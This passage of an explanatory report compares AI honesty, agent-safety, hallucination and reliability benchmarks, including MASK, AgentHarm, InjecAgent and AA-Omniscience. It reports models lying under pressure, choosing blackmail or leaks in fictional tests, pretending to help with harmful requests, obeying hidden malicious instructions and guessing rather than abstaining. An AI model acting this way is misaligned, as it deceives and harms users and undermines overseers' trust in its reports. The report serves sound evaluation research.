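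The negative correlation may partly reflect how honesty is scored. Only lies count against a model, and smaller models probably have fewer stable beliefs to contradict, which would raise their scores for a reason unrelated to honesty. In a post about *The MASK Benchmark*, its creators wrote that other versions of the measure gave somewhat weaker correlations, though still negative. They were confident that honesty did not improve with scale, but not that it got worse.

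*Smarter Models Lie Less*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues for a more optimistic view. It compares scores on the MASK leaderboard with results on three capability benchmarks:

| Capability benchmark | Correlation with MASK | 95% confidence interval | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.15 | -0.21 to 0.50 | 28 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.70 | 26 |
| LiveBench | 0.47 | 0.15 to 0.71 | 24 |

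Gemini 2.5 Pro lied unusually often for a model of its ability. Without it, the three correlations rise to 0.32, 0.58 and 0.59.

The two analyses don't directly contradict each other. They cover different sets of models, and one uses training compute while the other uses test results, which also reflect what developers do after the main stage of training. If developers who produce strong models also put more work into honesty, ability and honesty will rise together even if greater ability doesn't make a model more honest. The LessWrong post raises this possibility and suggests that the hidden cause could be the amount of training on human feedback.

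Individual results from the leaderboard, which Scale Labs runs on 500 private cases, show how loosely honesty follows ability. These are some of the models from 2024 and the first half of 2025:

| Model | Honesty score (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 87.9 ± 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 82.1 ± 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.0 ± 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3 ± 3.3 |
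| o1-Pro | 61.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61.4 ± 2.0 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 55.9 ± 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.9 ± 5.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 47.5 ± 1.7 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 46.8 ± 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 44.5 ± 1.7 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4, the larger model of the same generation. Claude 3 Opus scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, although it was about a year older, and Llama 3.1 405B scored higher than the newer Llama 4 Maverick. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about ten points higher with thinking than without it. o3-mini scored 49.7, 48.9 and 46.8 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with overlapping margins of error.

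*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists developers' own results for four of these models on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. o3-mini was far ahead with 77.2%, followed by GPT-4o with 53.6%, Llama 3.3 70B with 50.0% and Mistral Large with 44.0%. On MASK, GPT-4o was the most honest of the four, while o3-mini and Mistral Large were the least honest, at about the same level. The model versions may not match exactly, and four models are far too few to establish a trend.

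The developer seems to matter more than capability. In this selection, every Claude model scores higher than every model from another company. Ren and colleagues reached a similar view from their compute results. They thought high honesty scores probably came from design decisions and fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour.

Results for newer models are still mixed. In one case, a new model was more honest than the ones before it. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 95.4% on MASK, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It was also slightly better than Opus 4.6 at rejecting questions with false premises (80% versus 76%).

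That trend reversed with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reported was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. In some circumstances, it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with added safety filters, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's report, describes it as the most capable public model at the time of its release. A buyer who chose the most capable model in early September 2026 would therefore have got one that its own developer rated as a step backwards on honesty under pressure.

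*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's five-week project, also reports a split among the seven newer models tested. Accuracy still rose with compute, and most of the models followed the original pattern for honesty, with several on or below the old trend line. But two were much more honest than the trend predicted, and were also among the most accurate. The preview doesn't name these two or give their scores, and the compute figures for closed models are estimates. Still, the two models are hard to reconcile with the idea that great knowledge makes a model dishonest.

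MASK measures only one kind of bad behaviour, so the Center for AI Safety averages it with five other tests in the Risk Index it describes in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Such an average makes the most sense if safety tests have as much in common as capability tests do.

### Safety tests for agents

Wang and colleagues tested whether more capable models are also safer when they work as agents, meaning that they act through software tools. They ran up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks and measured knowledge separately with MMLU and GPQA. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and identifies which were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks when told to.

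The results of R-Judge show how much depends on the scoring formula. Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless, so it is high when there are few false alarms. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records the model catches. Two models made almost opposite errors:

| Model | Harmless records cleared | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe records caught (derived) |
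|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 52% | about 100% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 76% | about 55% |

Llama 3.1 8B labeled almost everything unsafe. It would catch every dangerous action in an office, but staff would soon stop reading its warnings. Staff could take each of o3-mini's warnings seriously, but it would miss nearly half of the dangerous actions.

Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.71 for balanced accuracy but only 0.16 for specificity, with both calculated from the same answers. Models that knew more were better judges overall but only slightly better at avoiding false alarms. Whether a researcher concluded that this kind of safety increases with knowledge would therefore depend on which metric they reported.

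Another problem with R-Judge's official measure, the F1 score, is that it gives no direct credit for clearing a harmless record. It combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them, be right in 52.7% of its warnings, and score 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five could tell unsafe records from harmless ones to some extent. The careful o3-mini scored 0.702, only 0.012 higher than that program would.

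The choice of benchmark matters as much as the choice of formula. Three of the four benchmarks had results for the same 18 models, and each put them in a different order. AgentDojo had results for only five models, too few to include. Higher is safer in the first three columns:

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 30.4 |
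| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 77.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 50.0 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 44.0 |

Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm, the worst on R-Judge specificity and close to the worst on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect incompetence, because the benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. If so, a more capable version could be more dangerous without being more willing to do harm. Deceptive answers can also distort safety scores, for example when a model only pretends to help with a harmful request and the judge scores the answer as real help.

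Wang and colleagues object to using one benchmark as a substitute for another. They don't regard the disagreement between benchmarks as a fault in any of them, since they test different behaviour. When they looked for a common factor among the 18 models' safety and knowledge scores, a standard statistical check didn't support one, and the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. The panel is small and the analysis exploratory, but the results don't support the idea of a general safety factor comparable to the one for capability.

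Safety tests can agree when they measure the same thing. AgentHarm and jailbreak tests both concern a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. After adjustment for knowledge, AgentHarm results had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). Neither R-Judge specificity nor InjecAgent showed a clear link with resistance to jailbreaks.

### Why small panels mislead

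Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.02) between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety. In their first seven models, the correlation was -0.64, and they came close to reporting a trade-off in which models that refused harmful tasks also raised more false alarms. Such a trade-off would make sense if some models were simply too cautious.

The small panel also made one correlation look too strong. Among the first nine models, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, so avoiding false alarms looked like just another aspect of knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16.

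Chance can produce strong correlations when there are few models. The team drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and in a quarter of the groups the correlation between specificity and AgentHarm was at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would correlate that strongly about as often. With 18 models, unrelated rankings would do so only about one time in thirty.

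Models from the same company often behave alike, so adding more of them provides less independent evidence. When Wang and colleagues left out one company at a time, the correlation of 0.02 ranged from -0.22 to 0.39. The same caution applies to *Smarter Models Lie Less*, where removing Gemini 2.5 Pro meant removing two or three entries.

Another of the team's tests put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. Among 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores tended to behave less safely (correlation -0.44). Higher knowledge scores also went with more success at customer-service tasks for a shop (correlation 0.60).

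That finding also weakened as the panel grew. Among six more models, the correlation was 0.54, and among another 13 it was 0.01. For all 40, it was -0.16, and the data were consistent with both the original figure and no relationship. The correlation between knowledge and resistance to jailbreaks instead rose from 0.08 among 21 models to 0.34 among 41. The team ran each model only once on each benchmark, so some of these changes may also come from variation between runs.

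Differences between companies were easier to find. In the larger panel, models with similar knowledge scores differed considerably in safety depending on which company made them. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of the company at 0.34 for blackmail and leaks and 0.57 for jailbreaks, on a scale where 0 means no difference between companies and 1 means the company accounts for all the variation. Within companies, the correlation between knowledge and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged close to zero. Each company had only a few models in the comparison, so the estimates are rough. They also don't show which training decisions caused these differences.

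## How scoring rules reward guessing or admitting ignorance

Suppose a test asks a language model for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about. If the model names a random day, it has about one chance in 365 of being right. Accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply, so guessing earns about 1/365 of a point on average and admitting ignorance earns zero. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses will typically gain about one point and state about 364 false birthdays, and it will score slightly higher than an otherwise identical model that admits ignorance every time.

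### Why guessing survives training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response on any test that marks answers simply right or wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

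Some false answers originate in the first stage of training, not in testing. At this stage, a model learns to predict text, and birthdays follow no pattern that would let it work them out. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at the end of this stage. Later training could teach it to say that it doesn't know. But developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, and most benchmarks give no credit for such an answer. Of ten popular benchmarks the team examined, nine gave none, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

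In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two models from OpenAI, where most of them worked. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. It answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but a ranking by accuracy would still put it below o4-mini.

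The proof shows what such tests reward, but not how strongly developers respond. Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, although Anthropic competes on much the same benchmarks as other developers. Developers evidently have some freedom to train models that admit ignorance, even if those models lose a few points of accuracy.

### Penalties for wrong answers

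The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let q be the chance that an answer is right and L the penalty if it is wrong. A right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, so the average score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × L

This is above zero only when q is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the evaluator sets the penalty at t / (1 − t). For t = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, and for t = 0.95 it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The table shows what an answer is worth on average under each penalty:

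| Chance of being right | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 19 (t = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | -0.20 | -11.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | -7.00 |
| 90% | 0.80 | -1.00 |
| 97% | 0.94 | 0.40 |

A model that has 90% confidence in its answer should give it under the first rule and abstain under the second. The first rule might suit a pub quiz, and the second might suit a question about the maximum dose of a drug.

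Several Indian entrance exams use penalties of this kind, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule beforehand, whereas most AI evaluators who penalise errors don't tell the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question's instructions in the main benchmarks, instead of adding more specialised hallucination tests. If the threshold is hidden, a higher penalty favours models that answer less often. If it is stated, the same model can do well under both high and low penalties by adjusting how often it answers.

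The 2026 article tests how the scoring rule affects a decision that a developer might face. The researchers added a simple check to four leading models. The model answers a question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. These are the scores on SimpleQA when the instructions didn't mention any scoring rule:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 1 and check |
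|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models if scoring by accuracy alone, but would adopt it for all four if scoring with a penalty of 1.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

Telling the models the scoring rule also helped. Without the check, GPT-5's score under a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores under larger penalties. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that every model without the check scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

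A scoring rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, it doesn't ensure that the model knows its own chance of being right. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that 12 versions of small open models responded much more to the wording of the prompt than to the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, and on 91% when Moon added a line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the abstention rate, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct.

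These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result may not carry over to the leading ones, but there are signs of the same problem elsewhere. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models that were told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. According to Moon, abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose, and the researchers got better results by applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards. A company that needs a strict threshold may therefore do better to enforce it in its own software than to write it into the instructions. It would first have to check that stated confidence tracks accuracy on its own kind of question, because in Moon's tests a threshold tuned on one set of questions worked less well on another.

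Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating a threshold also has a drawback. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, so a test that always states a threshold doesn't show how the model behaves without one.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience applies a penalty of 1. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had GPT-5 write the questions from authoritative publications, then filter and revise them. Each question had to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answer, have a single short answer, and make sense to somebody who had never seen the source. One early question was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many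 cases do, so the revised question was which Privy Council case did so in 2020.

The model gets no documents and no search tool. The instructions ask for the answer alone and tell the model to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. They don't state the size of the penalty. A second model then compares each reply with the reference answer and puts it in one of four groups: correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). A partly correct reply is accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the answer is 24.8. Three figures follow from the counts:

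- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues called the last figure the Omniscience Index. It runs from -100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

The four groups leave little room for a hedged answer. One example question in the grading instructions is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. In the sample reply, the model says it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, and the reply would give a student two names to look up, but it counts as not attempted and gets no credit.

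### What the penalty changed in November 2025

GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied with Grok 4 for the highest accuracy, at 39%. Its hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to 81% of the 61 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right. That makes 49.4 wrong answers, and a net score of 39 − 49.4 = -10.4. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%, and it came first with a net score of 4.8. The table gives the same calculation for four models, using rounded percentages, which is why Opus comes out at 5.3 here:

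| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 30.7 | 33.3 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 21.8 | 62.2 | -5.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49.4 | 11.6 | -10.4 |

For every 100 questions, GPT-5 gave three more correct answers than Opus and about 19 more wrong ones. Even Opus got only a little over half of its definite answers right. Of the 36 models, only Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero.

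The gap between GPT-5 and Opus is much smaller in a general index. If the current Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and non-hallucination 5%, had existed in November 2025, GPT-5 would have earned 3.9 points for accuracy and 0.95 for non-hallucination, or 4.85 in all. Opus would have earned 3.6 and 2.6, or 6.2. The 15-point difference in net score would have shrunk to 1.35 points in the index, which GPT-5 could have made up by scoring 9 points higher on FrontierCode.

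### The current leaders

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published, and corrected or added others. Most models score lower than before as a result, and scores from the two versions are not comparable. These were the leaders at the beginning of November 2026, with the general index of October for comparison:

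| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, max effort (68%) | Claude Fable 5.1, extra-high effort (67%) | Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort (66%) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (4%) | Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) | Command A+ (14%) |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (54) | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) | Claude Fable 5.1 (46) |
| Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | GPT-6.1 Sol (55) |

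Opus 5.5 does well on both the net score and the general index. The two OpenAI models just behind it on the index are not in the top three on any AA-Omniscience measure.

Readers can also use Artificial Analysis's published figures to work out how the leading models fail. Fable 5.1 at maximum effort got 68 questions in 100 right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22 wrong, a hallucination rate of around 69%. That is closer to GPT-5's rate than to Claude 4.1 Opus's, though the questions were different. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply about 59 right answers, fewer than five wrong ones, and 37 abstentions or partial answers. A lawyer would find Carbon's definite answers right about 93% of the time and Fable's about 76%, but Fable would correctly answer nine questions in 100 that Carbon left open.

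Argon is not among the top three on net score. With a net score below 46 and a rate of 4%, it can't have answered many more than 48 questions in 100 correctly. It seldom misleads users, but on questions this hard it leaves them to look up about half the answers themselves.

### Law, health and business

No model led in all six fields in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in the combined science field. These were also the top three models overall, so a hospital using the overall ranking would have had Grok 4 on its shortlist, but not as its first choice. Lower down, a model's field and overall ranks could differ more. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came seventh in the science field and 16th overall.

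A first place is of limited use to a buyer. Across all fields, Grok 4 gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. Newer models have since replaced all three leaders, so the results can show a buyer that it is worth comparing models by field, but not which model to buy now. The questions also ask only for short facts, such as the county where a disputed farm lay, and answering them is a small part of a lawyer's or doctor's work.

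A hospital could check a model itself by running the questions that Artificial Analysis publishes. In the first version, overall results on the 600 public questions closely matched those on the full set, but Jackson and colleagues warn that the public set is too small to give reliable results for a single field.

### Weaknesses of the metric

A model that never answered anything would score zero. In November 2025, it would have ranked fourth of 36 models, ahead of every model that gave more wrong answers than right ones. Under the current index weights, it would also get five points for never hallucinating, slightly more than GPT-5's 4.85.

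Jackson and colleagues reply that no real model came close to always staying silent. The most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. They suggest that a later version could lower the penalty to 0.5, so that a model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of zero. But a penalty of 0.5 would make it worthwhile to answer at any confidence above one third, including when the answer is probably wrong. The current penalty is also defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because a model that is wrong more often than right is then worse than one that never answers. An always-silent model is easy to spot, since its accuracy is zero.

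Whether a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good depends on the work. Kalai and colleagues make this objection to the +1 and −1 rule in general. An invented meaning for an acronym costs much less than an invented weight limit for a lift, yet the rule sets the same 50% threshold for both, though they think that is arguably better than the 0% threshold implied by accuracy. The choice affects the ranking as well as the scores. This table recalculates the four models' results with other penalties:

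| Penalty | Claude 4.1 Opus | Grok 4 | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 36 | 39 | 39 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | -10 | -6 |
| 3 | -56 | -78 | -109 | -50 |
| 19 | -548 | -703 | -900 | -399 |

Haiku answers far fewer questions correctly than the other three models, but it ranks first once a wrong answer loses three points. At that penalty, none of the four should answer such questions from memory without a further check. The models might have abstained more if the instructions had mentioned a penalty of 3 or 19, so the lower rows show only how their actual answers would have scored under those penalties.

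Unlike the net score, the hallucination rate can reward a model for abstaining at random. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 50 right has a hallucination rate of 100% and a net score of zero. If it abstains on half the questions at random and gets 25 right and 25 wrong, its hallucination rate falls to 33%, while its net score stays at zero. The model is no better at telling what it knows, and half of its answers are still wrong, but the current index would give it 5.8 points instead of 5. Moon's results suggest that this could happen in practice, since a change of wording can make a model abstain much more often without making it follow the threshold. A buyer should therefore read the hallucination rate together with accuracy.

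The ban on search tools is harder to judge. Many people now use models that can look things up, and these might find the county of the disputed farm in seconds. Jackson and colleagues answer that a model needs knowledge to search well. One that hasn't learned that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful. A model that recognises the gaps in its knowledge can also better judge when to search. Kalai and colleagues add that accuracy still rewards a guess whenever a search finds nothing. These are good reasons to test memory, but they don't show that the ranking would stay the same with search.

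The questions are all in English, and many come from American and British sources, so a French notary can learn little from the law score. GPT-5 also wrote the questions, so their wording could favour OpenAI's models, though GPT-5 still had a negative score in the first version.

### Recall and faithfulness to a document

Vectara's summarising test counts a statement as an error if the source document doesn't support it, even if the statement is true. Suppose a company's annual report gives its revenue as £410 million, and the company later corrects the figure to £401 million. If a model summarised the report, the test would accept the outdated figure and count the corrected one as an error. AA-Omniscience provides no source document and judges answers only on whether they are true.

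Kalai and colleagues similarly distinguish errors that contradict the user's prompt from errors that contradict the outside world. As an example of the first kind, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, although the question contained all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, counted correctly.

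The two kinds of test can rank models differently because they reward different things. Larger models tend to recall more facts, as Jackson and colleagues found, but a small model can write a faithful summary if it reads carefully and adds nothing. Wide knowledge may even be a handicap if the model adds true details from memory to a summary. A model can also keep its hallucination rate low on AA-Omniscience by declining the hard questions, but it has little reason to decline to summarise a readable document.

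The two tests also differ in which answers they count, which helps explain why the rates Stanford HAI reports for them are so far apart. AA-Omniscience chooses questions that leading models find hard, and its rate leaves out every question the model got right. Vectara counts errors across all the summaries, most of which are sound.

An insurer that wants summaries of claim files should look first at faithfulness, while a nurse who asks a chatbot a question without attaching a document depends on recall and abstention. Many products for professionals combine the two tasks, since the model searches a database and then writes an answer from what it finds. Such a product can fail because the model answers from memory instead of searching, or because it searches and then misreports the result. Neither a faithfulness test nor a test of recall and abstention covers both failures.

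## Why average success does not show reliability

Accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates are all averages over many questions, so none of them shows whether a model that gets a question right once will get it right again. This gap matters most for agents, which may do the same job hundreds of times a week without anyone checking each result.

Suppose an airline tests two agents on 100 kinds of customer request, and each agent succeeds 80% of the time. The patchy agent always succeeds on 80 kinds and always fails on the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of success on every kind. An evaluator would usually report pass@1, the average chance of success in one attempt, which is 80% for both.

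The agents differ when the airline makes each request five times and counts only the requests an agent handles correctly every time. The expected share of such requests is pass^5, the average of p^5 over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task. For the patchy agent, p is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on 20, so pass^5 is still 0.80. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every task, so pass^5 is 0.8^5, or about 0.33.

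*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)^2 over all tasks, where p is the agent's chance of succeeding on a task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail.

| | Patchy agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
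| Success in one attempt (pass@1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Success in all of five attempts (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Success in at least one of five attempts (pass@5) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

An agent that failed at everything would also have an outcome consistency of 1.00, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

The patchy agent is easier to supervise, like the model that failed only on handwritten invoices, because the airline can send the 20 kinds of request it fails on to staff. The erratic agent also fails on about 20 requests in each round, but which ones vary from round to round. After five rounds it has failed at least once on about 67 of the 100 kinds, so staff would have to check everything.

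The erratic agent has an advantage when the airline can easily tell whether an attempt worked. The airline can then retry failed requests, and at least one of five attempts will almost certainly succeed. Programmers can often do this because automated tests can reject faulty code. Retrying doesn't help the patchy agent with its 20 bad requests. But it is also little help with the erratic agent if a failed attempt has already refunded the wrong customer.

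Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. In their view, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. That evidence, they add, may no longer be valid when a company changes the model, the prompt or a tool. They recommend reporting whether a model succeeds in all of k attempts.

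They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so it is wrong to multiply their success rates as if they were independent. The 0.33 for the erratic agent comes from multiplying success rates this way, so anyone evaluating a real agent should repeat the runs instead of calculating pass^5 from an average.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, took their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show more than a good average. They divide reliability into four dimensions with 12 metrics, each of which runs from 0 to 1:

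| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it runs again under the same conditions? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
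| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm follows? | Compliance, harm severity |

Outcome consistency, from the airline example, belongs to the first dimension. For robustness, the simplest metric to picture is the one for reworded instructions:

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on the original tasks, with a maximum of 1

An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 68% of the reworded ones scores 0.85. Because the formula compares only totals, it misses changes that cancel out. For example, an agent would score 1 if, after the rewording, it failed ten tasks it had previously completed and completed ten it had previously failed.

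The Brier score measures predictability:

Brier score = 1 − the average of (c − y)^2

Here c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. The first always states 70% confidence and scores 0.79. The second states 95% when it succeeds and 30% when it fails, and scores 0.97. The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which results to check because the agent lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

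For safety, the two metrics combine into one score:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A violation means breaking a stated rule, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, always with medium severity, scores 0.95.

### How reliability moved against accuracy

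The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. They also attempted 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service.

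Each model did every task five times. The team also had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with the kinds of typing errors and abbreviations real users make. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. In another set of runs, the team changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses. After each task, the model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model judged whether the tested model had broken any rules.

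Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, even for the latest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, but they don't rule out other causes. The leading models from all three companies had similar overall reliability, so a buyer could not have solved the problem by changing supplier.

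The dimensions improved at different rates:

- Calibration improved noticeably. The Claude models were particularly good at it on both benchmarks.
- Safety also improved, and the most capable model from each company generally broke the fewest rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but carried them out in a different order.
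- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones.
- Robustness to tool faults and format changes was already near the maximum for most models. Robustness to rewording varied widely, with modest gains in the latest models.

Many models could therefore handle a broken tool but not a customer's reworded request. A company that tested an agent only with tidy instructions written by its own staff could easily miss this weakness.

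The order of the models changed most on consistency. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The test settings may also have added variation, since the team turned off deliberate randomness where it could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran at their defaults. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable overall than models without reasoning, but their lead was smaller in reliability than in accuracy.

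Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two such models with the same accuracy can still differ as much as the patchy and erratic agents do.

However, their measures partly depend on accuracy. An agent with a 95% chance of success on every task would have an outcome consistency of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the erratic agent at 80%. The Brier score also tends to rise as failures become rarer. More accurate models should therefore have gained some reliability automatically, which makes the small improvement more striking. But two of the three robustness metrics had little room to rise, which held back the overall score without reflecting any weakness in the models.

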